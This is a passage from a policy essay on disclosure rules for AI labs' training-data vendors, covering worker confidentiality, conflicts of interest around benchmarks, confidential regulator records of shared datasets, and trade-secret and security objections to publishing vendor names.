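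The program's largest omission is private deals, but it also misses much published reporting. It can't open most paywalled pages, and much of what the public knows about Mercor's finances comes from The Information, which charges for its articles. It searches in English, so it would probably miss Chinese accounts such as Huxiu's. About 80% of the relationships in a given month appear in only one document, so missing one article can leave a relationship out entirely.

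Adding vendors to the starting list would be an easy improvement. The program would then search for each new name back to November 2022 without further changes. It would still find only what somebody had chosen to publish, but it would collect scattered reports about vendors in one place, where contradictions would be easier to find.

### What workers are allowed to know

The people who write training tasks could check some of a lab's statements, but many, like the Mercor writer Katya, don't know which lab they are working for. A confidentiality agreement can also stop a worker who guesses the client's name from telling anyone.

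A lab has some good reasons to hide its name from contractors. An unusual set of tasks can reveal its plans to a competitor, and contractors often work for several vendors. Hiding the name can also make ratings fairer, since a person who likes Claude and dislikes ChatGPT might score their answers differently if the instructions identified them.

Secrecy also prevents workers from refusing to help a company they object to, because they don't know which company their project is for. If a lab claims that its raters earn at least $30 an hour, a rater who earns $18 won't know that the claim is about his or her own project. The secrecy that protects a lab from its competitors therefore also keeps workers from giving regulators the evidence they would depend on.

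Existing whistleblower protections don't fill this gap. SB 53 protects a developer's employees who are responsible for certain safety risks, but a vendor's contractors aren't the developer's employees and usually aren't responsible for its safety. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, published a transparency template in 2024 for companies that hire data vendors, but Shen and colleagues say companies have rarely adopted protections proposed for data workers.

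As a compromise, vendors could tell workers the client's name after a project ends. The ratings would be complete by then, and information about the order would be less useful to a rival. Vendors could still require workers to keep the tasks confidential, except in reports to a regulator about pay, safety or false public statements. Because workers would learn the client's name too late to refuse a project they object to, vendors could also let them exclude particular companies when they sign up.

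### Which disclosure serves which purpose?

It makes more sense to start with a specific question and require the least information that would answer it than to have a single rule that labs must be "transparent about data." Such a rule would probably produce long documents that don't answer anyone's questions.

| Question | Useful disclosure | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Do labs depend on the same vendors? | Five largest vendors and their approximate shares of spending | The public, once a year |
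| What did a lab try to improve? | The main abilities it targeted in post-training | The public, when it releases a model |
| Can readers trust a test score? | Business between the tester and the developers it ranks | The public, next to the score |
| Whose standards did the model learn? | Raters' expertise, countries and pay, with the main instructions | The public, after the project |
| Where did faulty or stolen data go? | Full supplier lists, contracts and records of shared datasets | A regulator, in confidence |

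The five-vendor limit on the public list follows the transparency index, which asks about the five largest sources of each kind of data. A lab could report each vendor's share of its spending on outside data in bands, such as 10% to 25%. If four labs reported that the same vendor received more than a quarter of this spending, the public would know that a failure at that vendor could affect most of the industry. The list would also have to include major subcontractors, because a vendor may fill an order through another vendor, as Scale once did through Mercor.

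A short description of the targets would be enough. A statement such as "We bought tasks in corporate law, accounting and spreadsheet use" would help readers interpret a model's sudden improvement at accounting. It would also help researchers decide what to test, since they could look for abilities that worsened while the lab focused on those areas.

For a leaderboard, the financial incentive statement that Bansal and Maini propose could be a single sentence: "In the past year, the maker of this test sold legal training tasks to the developers of the first- and third-ranked models." It should specify what was sold, because a vendor that sold one of these labs photographs of traffic lights would also have a financial tie to it, but the photographs would hardly help its model on a legal test.

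Confidential records would be most useful when something goes wrong. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write that data providers have significant indirect influence over AI systems, even when they take no direct part in building the models. They distinguish between stopping a harm, correcting its cause, compensating the people affected and preventing the harm in the first place. All four are harder when nobody can trace a fault to its source.

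Suppose a vendor sells five labs the same set of medical tasks, and one rubric rewards answers that recommend a dangerous dose. A doctor notices the mistake in one lab's chatbot. That lab can remove the task and retrain its model, but it may not know who else bought the set. A regulator with records of shared datasets could tell the vendor to warn the other labs. The records would also help after a theft such as the Mercor breach, when each customer needs to know whether its tasks were stolen.

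SB 53 sets a precedent for confidential reporting to a government by requiring large developers to send summaries of some risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. If supplier records were reported the same way, a regulator could check the labs' reports against the vendors'. If a lab reported paying a vendor $40 million and the vendor reported receiving $60 million, one of them would have to explain the difference. The check wouldn't catch an omission that both companies agreed on, so complaints from workers would still matter.

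### Trade secrets and security

Labs give two main reasons for withholding this kind of information. For 27 of the index's 100 questions, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary and that secrecy protects its competitive advantages. Google gave more specific reasons, including that details about training data and its sources could help an attacker plant harmful data.

Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the names of large vendors. Mercor's top customers are already public, and the press has reported many other relationships between labs and vendors. A rival lab gains little from learning that Anthropic buys from Surge, since it probably buys from Surge too. Exact sums and the names of small suppliers are more sensitive, because a new contract with a startup that makes only chemistry environments would reveal a lab's plans.

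Targets are also more sensitive than names, but how sensitive depends on how detailed the disclosure is and when it is published. A competitor could use news of this month's orders, but it would learn much less from the words "tax and accounting" in a document published with the finished model, because by then it could test the model's tax skills itself. Several developers with serious competitors already list their post-training targets, including Amazon, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

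Google's concern about planted data is reasonable. An attacker who knows that a vendor supplies a lab could apply to work for the vendor and submit tasks with hidden faults. But large vendors recruit openly, so an attacker can already apply to them and guess who their customers are. Checking contractors' work would protect labs better than keeping vendors' names secret. The risk is more serious for an environment startup with a dozen employees and little security, so a rule could let labs disclose small suppliers to the regulator but not to the public.

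A regulator's records would attract hackers because they would put many labs' contracts in one place. The regulator could reduce the danger by recording only customers, dates, broad subjects and dataset identifiers, and leaving the tasks with the vendor. These records would be enough to trace a faulty dataset. The regulator would also need staff who understand the business, and Shen and colleagues point out that government agencies have few AI experts.

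The cost to small developers is easier to avoid. About five buyers account for most spending on outside data, so a disclosure rule that applied only to developers spending more than, say, $50 million a year on it would cover most of the market and exempt nearly every startup and university.

Large customers could ask for some of this information without waiting for a law. Developers that sell only to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers, and Wan and colleagues suggest this is partly because business customers need information. A hospital choosing a model could ask whether practising doctors wrote the medical rubrics, and whether the company that made a benchmark cited in the sales presentation had also sold training data to the developer.
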